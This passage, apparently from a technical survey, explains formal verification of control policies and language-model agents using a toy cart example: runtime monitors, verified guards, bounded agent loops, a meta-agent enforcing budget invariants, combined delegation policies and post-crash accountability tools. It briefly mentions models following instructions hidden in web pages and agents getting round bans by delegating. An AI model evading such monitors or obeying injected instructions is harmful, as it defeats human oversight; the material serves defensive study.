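SLOW is never worse than FAST, so its test stays as it is. FAST is as good as SLOW only at five or more, so the result is:

```
while d > 1:
    if d > 4 → FAST
    or true  → SLOW
```

The calculation has produced the corrected test and left the choice of speed open above four, where either speed is safe. Batz and colleagues prove that the bound holds however the remaining choices are made. A learning algorithm could therefore choose the speed above four to save time, without any risk of a crash on this track.

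One of their own examples is the game of Nim. Two players take turns removing one, two or three tokens, and whoever takes the last token loses. One player moves at random, and the other player's moves are open choices. The finished program wins with probability at least 2/3 if the random player goes first, however many tokens there are. The player to move can be forced to lose only if the number of tokens left is one more than a multiple of four. At most one of the random player's three moves leaves such a number, and the program can force a win from any other.

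The method is entirely mechanical for programs without loops, but for loops a person has to supply I, and finding a good one can be the hardest part of the work. If the aim is to maximize a quantity, there may be no best program. Suppose that at each step a program can either add 1 to n or stop and receive a reward of n/(n + 1). Adding 1 once more before stopping always increases the reward, but a program that never stops receives nothing.

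A designer may also have several goals that conflict. Verscht, Mertens and colleagues (2026), in *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs*, extend the method to this case. Their example is a robot much like the cart, with a goal five cells away and five units of time. Each step takes one unit. A fast step covers two cells and breaks the robot with probability 0.3, and a slow step covers one cell and breaks it with probability 0.05. (A robot that breaks on the step that reaches the goal still counts as arriving.) The designer wants the robot to arrive and to have time left:

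| Program | Probability of arriving | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| Slow until the last step, then fast | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| Fast on the first and last steps, slow in between | 0.67 | 2.64 |
| Always fast | 0.49 | 2.81 |
| A coin flip at the start: the first program with probability 0.4, otherwise the second | 0.74 | 2.10 |

None of these is best on both measures. The first three are found by giving each goal a weight, adding the weighted goals, and applying the single-goal method to the total. Changing the weights leads to different programs. Getting a result between those of two programs may require a coin flip, as in the last row. Verscht and colleagues checked all their theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

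The average in the second column of results includes the time left in runs that fail. A robot that breaks on its first step still has four units of time left, so "always fast" does well on this measure partly because it fails so often. A designer who cares about time left on arrival would have to count the time only in runs that reach the goal.

### Checking a network

The rules above require a program short enough to reason about. Trained networks need other methods. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides these into step-wise methods, which check one decision, and multi-step methods, which check a whole run.

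A step-wise check determines whether any input in a given range leads to an unsafe action. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. The range covers all the readings that sensor noise could produce in that situation, and the check is that "forward" never gets the highest score. The most mature tools do this kind of check, which doesn't require a model of the environment.

A policy can pass such a check and still crash. For example, a network might always stop the cart at a distance of one but choose FAST at two. It would pass a check on its decision at one, but the cart would go straight from two to zero.

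Checking even one decision exactly is NP-hard. Each hidden unit either passes on its total or outputs zero, so the earlier network with two hidden layers of 64 units has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Exact tools rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with network size.

Faster tools calculate a range that is guaranteed to include every real output but may be too wide. For example, suppose two hidden units both output d, and the score for FAST is the first minus the second, so it is always zero. If d is between 1 and 6, a tool that tracks each unit separately will calculate a range of −5 to 5 for the score. The Linux verifier lost precision in the same way when it tracked u and 800 − u separately. Splitting the inputs into 1 to 3 and 4 to 6 narrows the range to −2 to 2 for each part. More splits give narrower ranges, but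 the number of parts can grow exponentially.

In a multi-step check, the range from one decision becomes the input to the next, so the errors can build up. Here is what happens with the cart's original program on a dry track if the tool forgets which distance goes with which action:

| | Distances that can occur | Distances the tool reports |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| After one decision | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
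| After two decisions | 1 to 2 | 0 to 3 |

After the first decision, the cart goes FAST only if it is at four. The tool also pairs FAST with a distance of two, so it reports a crash that can't happen. Splitting the range at the program's own test, d > 3, would fix this. But a network can have many such boundaries, and the tool may have to split again at every step. Marzari and colleagues point out that the results become more conservative as the number of steps grows, and that there are no standard benchmarks for comparing multi-step tools.

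Memory can also cause false alarms. The cart that never goes FAST twice in a row starts at six with its flag at 0, so it is never at six with its flag at 1. A tool that doesn't rule out this combination may report a failure from a situation that can't occur. For a flag, we can list the combinations that occur. But a recurrent network's memory may contain hundreds of numbers, and standard tools can't determine which combinations of them a real run could produce.

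Some tools look for all the inputs that lead to unsafe actions, so that a designer can retrain the network or add protection for those inputs. On a collision-avoidance benchmark called VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method, PREMAP, found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. The approximate result is useful for finding faults, but it can't show that the network is safe outside the region it found.

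### Policies that choose at random

A network with a randomised policy usually gives every action at least a tiny probability, so the answer to whether it could ever go FAST at a distance of two is almost always yes. It is more useful to ask how likely the policy is to fail within a certain number of steps.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate an upper bound on the probability that a policy fails within a chosen number of steps, and prove that the bound holds. Their method groups similar states into regions. For each region, an optimisation tool finds the highest and lowest scores that the network can give each action, and the method converts these into a range of probabilities. It then works through the possible runs up to that number of steps, using the worst probability in each range.

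Suppose a policy goes FAST with probability 0.01 at a distance of two and 0.05 at a distance of three, and otherwise goes SLOW. On a dry track, FAST causes a crash from two but not from three. If the method treats two and three as one region, its only description of that region is that FAST has a probability of at most 0.05 and might cause a crash. Its upper bound on the probability of a crash at the next decision is therefore 0.05. If it splits the region, it gets the exact probabilities, 0.01 at two and 0 at three.

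The method keeps splitting a region until the range of probabilities is narrow enough. The number of parts it needs depends heavily on their shape. For one region in a task where a car follows another, it needed 450 rectangles, 334 octagons, or 25 shapes with sides that suited the policy's boundaries. Bacci and Parker used the method to verify policies for three tasks, with networks of up to two hidden layers of 64 units. In their model, all the randomness comes from the policy, so the model would need an extension to cover a cart that slips.

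### A verified program as a guard

If a network is too complicated to verify, a designer can verify a simpler program and let it take over when the network is about to do something unsafe. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to build such a guard. One of their examples is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. They start with a template for the program, with two unknown constants:

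push = θ₁ × angle + θ₂ × angular velocity

A search fits the constants so that the program imitates the network, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states. It found −12.05 and −5.87, so the program pushes back against both the tilt and the movement. Unlike a tree extracted from the network, the program only has to be safe and doesn't have to match the network closely.

To prove that a program is safe, a solver looks for a formula E that separates the states the program can reach from the unsafe ones. E must be positive in every unsafe state and zero or less in every starting state, and no step of the program may increase it. The program can then never reach an unsafe state. If the solver can't find E for all the starting states, the method tries a smaller group of them and finds other programs for the rest. The final program uses tests to switch between these programs. The search may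 never finish, but it did on all 15 tasks that Zhu and colleagues tried.

When the system runs, the guard predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If E is zero or less there, the guard allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the program's action. For the slippery cart, the guard would replace FAST with SLOW at a distance of four, because a slip would take the cart to zero.

Zhu and colleagues simulated each task 1,000 times, with 5,000 decisions per run. These are some of the results:

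| Task | Failures without the guard | Times the guard stepped in | Added running time | Steps to settle, network with guard | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 0 | 0 | 2.03% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

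The guard prevented all the failures. Over the 15 tasks, it added between 2.03% and 21.31% to the running time, with a median of 5.23%. The network is worth keeping because the program alone always took longer to bring the system to a steady state, as the last two columns show. On the oscillator, the network kept returning to the edge of the safe region, and about a quarter of the guard's actions there were unnecessary.

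A more detailed boundary lets the network do more, but takes longer to evaluate. In another test on the self-driving task, Zhu and colleagues allowed E to include eighth powers instead of only fourth. The guard stepped in 4% less often, but the added running time rose from about 7% to 27%. A designer with a tight time limit would probably prefer the simpler formula.

The guard makes only part of the system readable. A log can show that the network's action would have crossed the boundary and that the program acted instead. It doesn't explain the actions that the guard lets through, which made up all but 65 of the five million decisions in the pendulum test. The boundary is also hard to read. The pendulum program has three boundaries, and the first is a formula with 13 terms.

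### Checking that the model still fits

Every proof about a whole run depends on a model of the environment and on the property chosen. The three-case proof remains correct for a track on which FAST moves two cells, but it does not cover one on which FAST slips. The corrected program would be unsafe if a slip could move the cart five cells. Zhu and colleagues proved their results for simplified equations that advance in steps of a hundredth of a second, and a real pendulum follows these only approximately. When they made the pendulum heavier, they needed a new proof and a new guard. Their method produced both in under ten minutes, but someone first had to know that the weight had changed.

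Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, check for such changes while the system runs. They begin with a proof in this form:

starting condition → [(control; physics)*] safe

The proved statement is that if the starting condition holds, the system is safe after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the physical world responds. The controller in the proof usually allows several actions, and learning determines which one to use. A theorem prover then generates a controller monitor, which tests whether the proof allows an action, and a model monitor, which tests whether the last change in the world matched the model's equations.

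For the cart on a dry track, the controller monitor would allow FAST only at a distance of three or more. The model monitor would check that FAST had reduced the distance by two and SLOW by one. As long as the model monitor finds no mismatch, the agent can choose only actions that the controller monitor allows. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, the agent stays safe during and after training.

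If the model monitor finds a mismatch, the agent may take any action. Fulton and Platzer call this justified speculative control. They reason that the list of safe actions came from a model that has just turned out to be wrong. But the agent then has no guarantee, so a designer with a reliable default, such as stopping the cart, might prefer to use that.

The model monitor also reacts only after something has gone wrong. If the cart slips at six, the monitor detects it at two, in time to slow down. If it slips at four, the cart has already crashed by the time the monitor detects the slip. A series of normal moves doesn't prove the model is right. With a slip probability of 0.1, ten FAST moves in a row would all look normal about 35% of the time.

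Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that has to follow another without hitting it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting positions. It crashed from 10,492 of these without the monitors, but never crashed with the monitors. In a second test, the distance between the cars jumped by two units with probability 0.05 at each step, which the model didn't allow for. The car trained with monitors crashed from five positions, compared with 10,561 for the car trained without them. They also tried rewarding the agent for returning to situations the model described. When the jumps had a probability of 0.5, this reduced the crashes from 41 to 34. They don't report how much running time the monitors add.

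The first test also shows why the choice of property matters. The proof covered only collisions, and a car that drops far behind never collides with the one in front. The car with monitors lost the other car from 12,375 of the 12,848 positions and followed it properly from only 473, compared with 72 for the car without monitors. To rule out falling behind, a designer would have to prove a second property, such as a maximum distance between the cars.

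## Can the rules cover agents built on a language model?

Formal rules can cover almost everything an agent built on a language model does, except how the model arrives at its answers. The agent consists of the language model, which takes in text and returns text, and ordinary software called the harness. The harness sends text to the model, runs any tool named in the answer, adds the result to the text, and then either repeats these steps or stops. Developers often train the model partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that lead to completed tasks.

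If a language model drove the cart, the harness might run this loop:

```
repeat at most 20 times:
    answer := model(text)
    if answer = STOP then brake and return text
    move the cart as the answer specifies
    text := text + the new distance
```

Rules like those for the cart's first program can describe every line except the second, which runs a network with perhaps billions of weights. Readers would learn little from a trace of its arithmetic, as with the much smaller network earlier, so the rules treat the model as an oracle that takes text and returns an answer.

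The policy is the model and the harness together, since both help determine the next action. *Harness Policy Distillation* gives the probability of a run in the same form as for the cart at the start of this subject:

π(a₀ | Ω(s₀)) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | Ω(s₁)) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Here s is the harness's state, a is the model's answer, π gives the probability of each answer, and T gives the probability of the harness's next state. Ω turns the state into the text that the model receives. An engineer can work out much of T by reading the harness's code, but usually has to run the model to learn about π. Ω matters because it may leave out part of the state. If the text doesn't mention that only two rounds remain, the model can't plan for the limit.

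### A calculus for agent loops

The lambda calculus is a minimal formal language in which every program consists of functions. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, extends it to describe agents. The extended language has a construct for calling a model with a standing set of instructions, one for calling a tool, and one for choosing a branch by its label. Others add memory, random choice and checks on results. The loop has two rules, which in slightly simpler notation are:

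```
FIX-ZERO    fix₀ e v  →  v
FIX-STEP    fixₙ e v  →  e self v       where self(x) means fixₙ₋₁ e x
```

The loop's body, e, receives the current text, v, and a function called self, which starts another round with the limit reduced by one. When the limit reaches zero, the loop returns the current text.

Many agents follow a pattern called ReAct, which alternates between model calls and tool calls. Liu divides each round of a ReAct agent into seven phases: call the model, extract an action from the answer, look up the tool, call it, format the result, update the memory, and check whether to stop. To stop, the model picks a tool called "terminate", which returns its input unchanged. STOP has this role in the cart's loop. With a limit of two rounds, a run from a distance of four might be:

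```
fix₂ e "4"    the model answers FAST and the cart moves two cells
→ fix₁ e "4, 2"    the model answers SLOW and the cart moves one cell
→ fix₀ e "4, 2, 1"
→ "4, 2, 1"
```

Liu proves that a well-typed agent can get stuck only when a check rejects a result. The proof assumes that every tool returns something and that every label has a branch. A language model can return any text, so the harness needs a parser that turns each answer into one of the listed actions. If the model answers "go quickly", the parser has to map that to FAST or to a default. Otherwise, the program will have no branch to take.

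The calculus covers only models with a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely word. But Liu's first example of a production configuration has a temperature of 0.7. The limit on rounds holds at any temperature, because n falls whatever the model answers, but predicting the agent's result depends on the temperature.

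### How many rounds can the loop take?

Liu's termination theorem states that fixₙ ends after at most n unfoldings, meaning n uses of FIX-STEP, if every model and tool call returns. (Each call therefore needs its own timer.) The proof assumes that the body uses self at most once per round. This is true of the cart's loop, which either stops or goes round again, but the type system doesn't require it. Here is a well-typed body that uses self twice:

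e self x = self(self(x))

With a limit of three, the body runs once and starts two loops with a limit of two. Each of these runs the body once and starts two loops with a limit of one, and each of those runs the body once. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 unfoldings, more than the theorem's bound of three. With a limit of n, this body takes 2ⁿ − 1 unfoldings, which is 1,048,575 for a limit of 20.

A developer could have good reasons to write such a program. For example, an agent might summarise a long document by splitting it in half, calling itself on each half and merging the results. The loop would still end, because the limit falls with each nested call, but the agent could make far more model calls than the limit in the configuration file.

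The problem is that each use of self gets its own copy of the remaining limit. The cart's step budget avoids this because the configuration contains only one counter. With a shared counter, if the first half of the document uses 12 of the remaining 19 steps, the second half has 7 left. A type system could also solve the problem by rejecting any body that could use self more than once, but it would reject the document summariser too.

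Liu reports checking the proofs in the proof assistant Coq. The abstract gives 42 theorems with nothing left unproved, while a later section gives 43 finished proofs and five unfinished ones, including part of the proof that running a program preserves its type. Both accounts include termination among the finished proofs. The paper describes the formal statement of the termination theorem but doesn't print it, and whether the theorem is true depends on the exact wording. A statement that the loop always ends would be true of the body that uses self twice, but a statement that it ends within n unfoldings would be false without an added assumption about self.

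### What the loop can cost

Liu derives a cost bound from the termination theorem:

cost ≤ n × (cost of the most expensive call)

For 20 rounds at $0.01 per call, this gives $0.20. But it allows only one call per round, and a ReAct round has two, one to the model and one to a tool. Liu's own tests allow for both. For a research agent with a limit of 20 rounds, Liu predicts at most 40 calls and a maximum cost of $0.40, and the agent made 15 calls. The bound for an ordinary loop should therefore be n times the combined cost of the most expensive model call and the most expensive tool call. For the body that uses self twice, one $0.01 model call per unfolding would bring the total to $10,485.75.

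The price of a model call also tends to rise during a run, because the harness adds each result to the text. Suppose the text starts at 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) and grows by 1,000 each round. The twentieth call then sends 20,000 tokens, and all 20 calls send 210,000 in total, over ten times as much as 20 calls the size of the first. The formula is safe only if "most expensive" refers to the largest call that could occur in the run, so the harness also has to limit the length of the text.

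### What an exhausted loop returns

In the paper's overview, a loop with a limit of zero reduces to ⊥, a symbol for a stuck program with no result, but under the FIX-ZERO rule the same loop returns its input. Liu's big-step rule for ReAct agents covers only runs in which the model picks "terminate", so it gives no result when the rounds run out.

The choice affects whoever uses the result. The cart's run above ended at a distance of one because it had used both rounds. With a limit of three, the model could have answered STOP in the third round, and the loop would also have returned "4, 2, 1". A program that receives only this text can't distinguish the two runs, although in the first the cart never received a command to brake. The trace distinguishes them because the first run ends with FIX-ZERO and the second with STOP. A separate timeout result, like the one in the clocked interpreters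 described earlier, would let the calling program distinguish them too.

### Checking 835 configuration files

Developers often describe an agent in a short configuration file that lists its model, instructions, tools and limits. Liu used the calculus to build a checker for these files and ran it on 835 of them from public code repositories. The checker reported at least one error in 786 files (94.1%), which Liu calls structurally incomplete. The most common error was a missing "terminate" tool, in 483 files. The checker also reported missing instructions 282 times and a missing model 51 times.

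Most of these agents probably work. More than half of the files, 441, were for the CrewAI package, in which developers define tools in Python code rather than in the configuration file. Liu checked 50 errors from the other files by searching the repositories by hand. In 27 cases the item was missing, and in 23 the code or settings supplied it elsewhere. The checker's precision, the share of its reports that were right, was therefore 54%, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 67%. When Liu extended the checker to read the Python code as well, precision rose to 96% on the same sample and 100% on a larger one.

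Most of the 483 files without a "terminate" tool have another way to stop the agent. Of these files, 300 used packages that end the loop in their own code, and 95 set a maximum number of rounds. The checker found nothing to stop the agent in the other 88, about a tenth of all the files checked. That tenth is a better estimate of how many agents risk running without end than the 94.1% figure, which mainly reflects how often a configuration file doesn't contain the whole program. Anyone who wants formal rules for the agent therefore has to read the code too.

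### Checking each change before it happens

A bounded loop can still do damage within its limit, especially when several agents share money or data. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example with a shared budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, and agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing. Each purchase is within the budget, but if the agents act independently, they can spend a total of $105,000.

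Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, lets agents propose changes but not make them. Each agent sees only its own part of the system's state. A "meta-agent" sees all of it and is the only component that can change it. Despite its name, the meta-agent doesn't need a language model, because it only has to run through a list of invariants, such as "total spending is at most $100,000". It makes a change only if every invariant will still hold, and records each decision in a ledger. For the two purchases, the ledger might contain:

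```
1   A proposes to spend $45,000    approved    total $45,000
2   B proposes to spend $60,000    rejected    total would be $105,000, limit is $100,000
```

If B's proposal arrives first, the meta-agent approves it and rejects A's. Spending stays within the budget in either order, but the invariant doesn't determine which purchase is more useful.

To prove that this always works, Sterling has to deal with models that may answer differently each time. The proof uses an oracle trace, ω, which lists every answer from a model or tool in the order in which the agents receive them, and also settles which agent acts when. Once we fix the program, the starting state and ω, only one run is possible. In the style of the cart's rules, a configuration carries the answers still to come:

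```
ASK    ⟨ask; P, d, m, k+1, r·ω⟩  →  ⟨P, d, m + r, k, ω⟩
```

The rule takes the next answer, r, from the front of the list, adds it to the memory, and continues with the rest of the program. Nobody has to know the answers in advance. Sterling proves that for every possible ω, every state the system reaches satisfies the invariants if the starting state does. The idea is the same as in the three-case proof for the cart. The invariants hold at the start, only the meta-agent can change the state, and it never makes a change that breaks them. The result therefore holds even if a model invents facts or follows instructions an attacker hid in a web page.

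This check can be more reliable than the guard on a physical system, which has to predict where the system will go next. The meta-agent controls the total, so it can calculate the new value exactly.

One of Sterling's applications covers a public health programme's rules on paying for drug tests. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive test can have three detailed tests in 90 days. After a positive test, the limit becomes one every seven days. Suppose the patient has a negative detailed test on March 23, then a cheaper screening test on March 26 that detects opioids. The clinic orders a second detailed test that day to confirm the result. A billing agent with the old information would predict that the programme will pay, but the positive screening result has already changed the limit. The meta-agent has the latest screening result, the testing history and the bill together,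 so it can give the right answer.

A second theorem shows that the ledger gains exactly one entry for each decision by the meta-agent, that nothing else can add an entry, and that nobody can alter an entry afterwards. Each rejection includes the reason. These are properties of the formal system, but Sterling warns that real software has bugs and recommends a separate layer of monitoring around each agent.

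Sterling also leaves several problems out of scope:

- An invariant may not express the real policy. In Sterling's method, a person describes the problem in a structured vocabulary and a language model can derive the invariants from it, so someone still has to check that none are missing.
- The system may record an outside fact wrongly. The meta-agent would then apply the right rule to the wrong number, like the cart with a faulty distance sensor.
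- The ledger may reveal confidential information.
- The system may never do anything useful. A meta-agent that rejected every proposal would keep spending at zero and produce a complete ledger.

People supervising the system can also approve a change that violates an invariant, as long as they submit it in the right format. A reader of the ledger would then need to know who made the exception.

### Combining permissions and budgets

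Agents often act under several policies at once, such as those of a company, a team and the agent's own developer. An agent may also pass work to another agent that has different permissions. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, define how to combine such policies. For example, suppose an agent that audits invoices asks a specialist agent for help:

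| | Audit agent | Specialist agent | Specialist working for the audit agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security level | Medium | High | High |
| Tools | Read invoices, query orders, send email | Read invoices, query orders, edit records | Read invoices, query orders |
| Budget | $10 | $6 | $6 |
| Human approval | Not required | Required | Required |
| What to log | Costs | Tool inputs | Costs and tool inputs |

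The combined policy in the last column has the stricter security level, the smaller budget, and only the tools that both agents may use. It keeps every approval and logging requirement. Tripathi and colleagues prove that this policy is at least as strict as each original, and that any less restrictive policy would violate at least one of them. An agent therefore can't get around a ban on editing records by asking another agent to edit them.

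Taking the smaller budget is not enough when one agent calls several others at once. If the audit agent has $10 left and calls three specialists with limits of $6 each, every specialist gets $6, and together they can spend $18. This is the same mistake as giving each use of self its own copy of the remaining rounds. The solution is to reserve the money before any of the specialists start:

amount kept by the caller + sum of amounts given to helpers ≤ caller's remaining budget

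The audit agent could keep $1 and give each specialist $3. The harness has to make each reservation in a single uninterruptible step so that two specialists can't reserve the same dollar.

Tripathi and colleagues also count it as a failure if an agent uses its whole budget and leaves nothing usable. They propose reserving enough of the budget to save a draft or a checkpoint from which another run could continue, much as Ma and Wu's training loop reserved enough for its final evaluation. This guarantees that the agent has enough budget to try to save its work, but not that the attempt will succeed.

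In their evaluation, a system built on these rules intervened in 94.8% of the events that violated a policy, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. The missed violations don't contradict the proofs, which assume that the system has the right facts. Tripathi and colleagues separate the two sources of error:

P(allows an unsafe action) ≤ P(facts are wrong) + P(allows an unsafe action, given that the facts are right)

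The proofs concern only the last term. If another program labels a confidential contract as public, the rules, applied correctly, will allow the agent to email it to a customer. In many systems a language model does this labelling, so the facts the rules depend on may themselves come from an oracle.

### Training the model to fit the rules

A harness can reject a forbidden action, but a model that keeps proposing such actions will waste its rounds. *Harness Policy Distillation* trains the model to account for the harness's rules. In one example, the agent has to look up item 42 before giving a final answer. A short "control document" gives the harness's state, which is "lookup=pending; final=blocked" before the lookup and "lookup=complete; final=ready" afterwards.

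The method creates these documents by replaying recorded runs through the harness. It then trains the model on three tasks: predict the next action from the ordinary text, predict the same action with the document included, and predict the document from the text. When the agent is in use, the model receives only the ordinary text. The researchers tested a model with 8 billion weights on 583 tasks, with recorded tool results in place of live ones:

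| Training | Tasks completed | Runs that complied with the harness's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 3.1% | 19.9% |
| Copying recorded actions | 2.1% | 55.9% |
| Imitating a larger model | 15.6% | 66.2% |
| Harness Policy Distillation | 23.0% | 49.2% |

The method completed the most tasks, but imitating a larger model led to better compliance, so a model that has learned to follow the rules may still fail at its task. The documents seem to help with unfamiliar work. On 92 tasks from another collection, the full method completed 21.7%, while a version that learned the same actions without the documents completed 13.0%, the same as the model with no extra training. However, the difference is only eight tasks. A new harness also requires new training.

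About half of the runs still failed to comply after training, so a designer can't remove the checks from the harness. The harness's code determines what happens when the model proposes an unacceptable action, and training changes how often the model does so.

### What the trace leaves out

Suppose the cart's agent crashes, and its trace contains this round:

```
text sent to the model:   "4, 2"
model's answer:           FAST
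harness:                  moved the cart two cells
```

An investigator can see every call, every change of state, and why the loop ended. With the oracle's answers on record, they can also replay the harness with one answer changed. If the answer had been SLOW, the cart would have reached a distance of one, with room to stop. The replay also shows that the harness had no rule against FAST at a distance of two. An engineer can fix that fault without knowing anything about the model.

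The rules can't show why the model output FAST. The output might include a written explanation, but that is more text from the same oracle, and the rules don't check it against the computation that produced it. The investigator could send the model slightly different texts and see whether the output changes, but this requires access to the same version of the model and, if its output varies randomly, many repetitions. Even then, the trace would look the same whether the model had estimated the distance wrongly or had learned in training that arriving quickly earns more reward.

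## How could bounded, inspectable execution support accountability?

A bounded, replayable run gives investigators good evidence of what a policy did and what it would have done in other situations, but not of who should answer for it. After an accident, an inquiry usually has five questions to settle:

| Question | Formal tool | What the tool leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy ran? | A cryptographic commitment, which fixes a program or set of weights in advance | Whether the policy was a good one |
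| What did it observe? | A sealed log | Whether the sensors were right and the log is complete |
| Can someone else reproduce the run? | Execution rules, with all inputs and random seeds on record | Whether other hardware rounds numbers in the same way |
| What would it have done in other circumstances? | A solver that checks every path through the program | What would have happened next in the world |
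| Who answers for the design? | None | The whole question |

Bounding execution helps mostly with reproducing a run and with checking what the policy would have done in other circumstances. Reproduction is easier because the replay of a bounded run has to end. Checking other circumstances is easier because a solver has only a limited number of steps to examine.

### The cart after a collision

Suppose the cart runs its original program, which goes FAST at distances above three, on the track where FAST slips one time in ten and covers four cells instead of two. It starts at six, goes FAST to four, goes FAST again, slips and hits the obstacle. The log contains this decision:

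```
d = 4   ⟨if d > 3 …, 4, –, 3⟩ → ⟨FAST, 4, –, 2⟩ → FAST
```

An investigator replays it. Four is more than three, so TRUE applies, then ACT, and the program issues FAST within its budget. The software followed its rules. The investigator then changes the test to "d > 4" and runs the program from the same situation:

```
d = 4   ⟨if d > 4 …, 4, –, 3⟩ → ⟨if d > 1 …, 4, –, 2⟩ → ⟨SLOW, 4, –, 1⟩ → SLOW
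```

With the stricter test, the cart would have gone SLOW and stopped safely. But this decision takes three steps instead of two, so with a budget of two steps, the stricter program would have timed out and the outcome would have depended on the default action.

The investigator can also replay the unchanged program without the slip. The cart then reaches two, goes SLOW and stops at one. The crash therefore depended on both the threshold and the slip, and the replays don't determine which to blame.

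The same log would also fit a faulty sensor, as in the earlier example. If the cart slipped on its first move, it was already at two when the sensor reported four. Distinguishing the two explanations would require separate evidence, such as a video of the track.

The trace also doesn't show who chose the number 3 or whether anyone could have foreseen the slip, but test records might. A developer who tried 50 FAST moves on this track had a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one slip. If nobody ran such a test, the inquiry has to decide whether somebody should have.

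### Proving which policy ran

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show which policy ran. A tax authority can't publish the signs of fraud it looks for, because cheats would avoid them. Most people can't read code, and the code of a learning system shows how it learns but not the rule it learned. Even if the rule is public, a person can still wonder whether the authority applied it in their case.

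Kroll and colleagues aim instead for procedural regularity, which means that decisions follow an announced set of rules, applied consistently. It has four parts:

- Every decision uses the same policy.
- The decision-maker fixes and records the policy before knowing whom it will affect.
- Anyone who has the policy and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controls the random inputs, if there are any.

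A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. One common method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody knows how to find two files that produce the same string. Before the cart goes into service, its maker could join the program to a long random key and publish the hash of both. After a crash, the maker would give the program and the key to the investigator, who would calculate the hash again. If the maker had changed the 3 to a 4, the hashes would differ. The key keeps the program secret until the maker hands it over, because without a key a competitor could hash the program with each likely threshold and see which one matched.

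The commitment proves that the maker had this program on that date, but not that the cart ran it. Kroll and colleagues note that many American jurisdictions require voting machines to run certified software, but officials have often used uncertified updates.

A zero-knowledge proof narrows this gap. The maker commits separately to the policy, the input and the decision, then proves that this policy turns this input into this decision, without revealing any of them. A court can still order the maker to open the commitments. But the proof covers only the committed data, so it would still be valid if the sensor was wrong or a fault sent the wheels a different command.

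A maker could also lose the key, refuse to hand it over, or publish a commitment that nothing can open. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an authority could punish the maker and assume that the missing file would have counted against it, much as courts do when someone destroys evidence.

A policy can be procedurally regular without being good. For example, a fleet of carts that all go FAST at a distance of four can satisfy all four conditions.

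### Questioning the program with a solver

Changing one number and replaying the run answers one question at a time. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built a tool called soid that answers questions about many situations at once. It first runs the program with symbols in place of some or all of the input values and records the condition for each path. For the cart, this gives:

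```
d > 3              → FAST
d ≤ 3 and d > 1    → SLOW
d ≤ 1              → STOP
```

A solver, which is a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, then takes these paths and the investigator's question. The investigator can ask a factual question about what the program under investigation did, a "might" question about whether it would have acted in a certain way in at least one of a range of situations, or a "would" question about whether it would have done so in all of them. For example, the investigator can ask whether the cart might have gone SLOW at some distance from four to six. The solver finds no such distance, so the danger didn't depend on one exact reading. If the investigator asks whether the cart would have gone FAST at every distance from two to six, the solver answers no and returns a counterexample, such as three.

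Judson and colleagues tested the tool on a simulated crash. A car without the right of way enters an intersection because another car is signalling a right turn, but the other car goes straight and they collide. Three versions of the first car's software shared the same code, but their decision models were trained with different rewards. The "standard" car was penalized heavily for crashing and rewarded for speed. The "impatient" car was rewarded only for speed, and the "pathological" car was rewarded mostly for causing crashes.

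| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car enter the intersection? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Might it have stayed still if the other car's signal had been different? | Yes | No | No |
| Might it have stayed still if the other car's signal and position had been different? | Yes | No | Yes |

The pattern of answers distinguishes these cars, which the crash logs would not have done. The impatient car always goes. The pathological car ignores the signal but sometimes waits, which is consistent with letting another car pass in front of it and then hitting that car.

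The factual questions took about four seconds to answer, and the questions about the signal took about eight. Letting the position vary raised the number of paths from 3 to 19 and increased the time to between two and five minutes. "Might" and "would" questions generally took similar times.

The researchers knew in advance which three explanations they had to tell apart, and they chose their questions accordingly. Someone investigating a real crash wouldn't have such a list. A person using the tool still has to choose the questions and decide when to stop asking.

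Because soid analyses the whole program, it can also find faults outside the learned part. In a second test, a decision tree assessed people's health risk from their body mass index and other data. The program expected kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches, so an index of 35 would come out as about 0.05, and the tree wrongly gave a low risk. The tree was correct, so someone who examined only the tree would have missed the mistake.

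A program might loop forever on a new input, so Judson and colleagues ask the investigator to set a window within which it must reach a decision. If a policy has a step budget, the budget provides this window and the investigator doesn't have to guess it. A timeout also becomes one of the possible answers.

The tool assumes that the logs are accurate and that the program it analyzes is the one that ran. Commitments can help justify these assumptions. The tool handles only deterministic programs and doesn't yet support deep neural networks.

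### Did the policy steer towards the crash?

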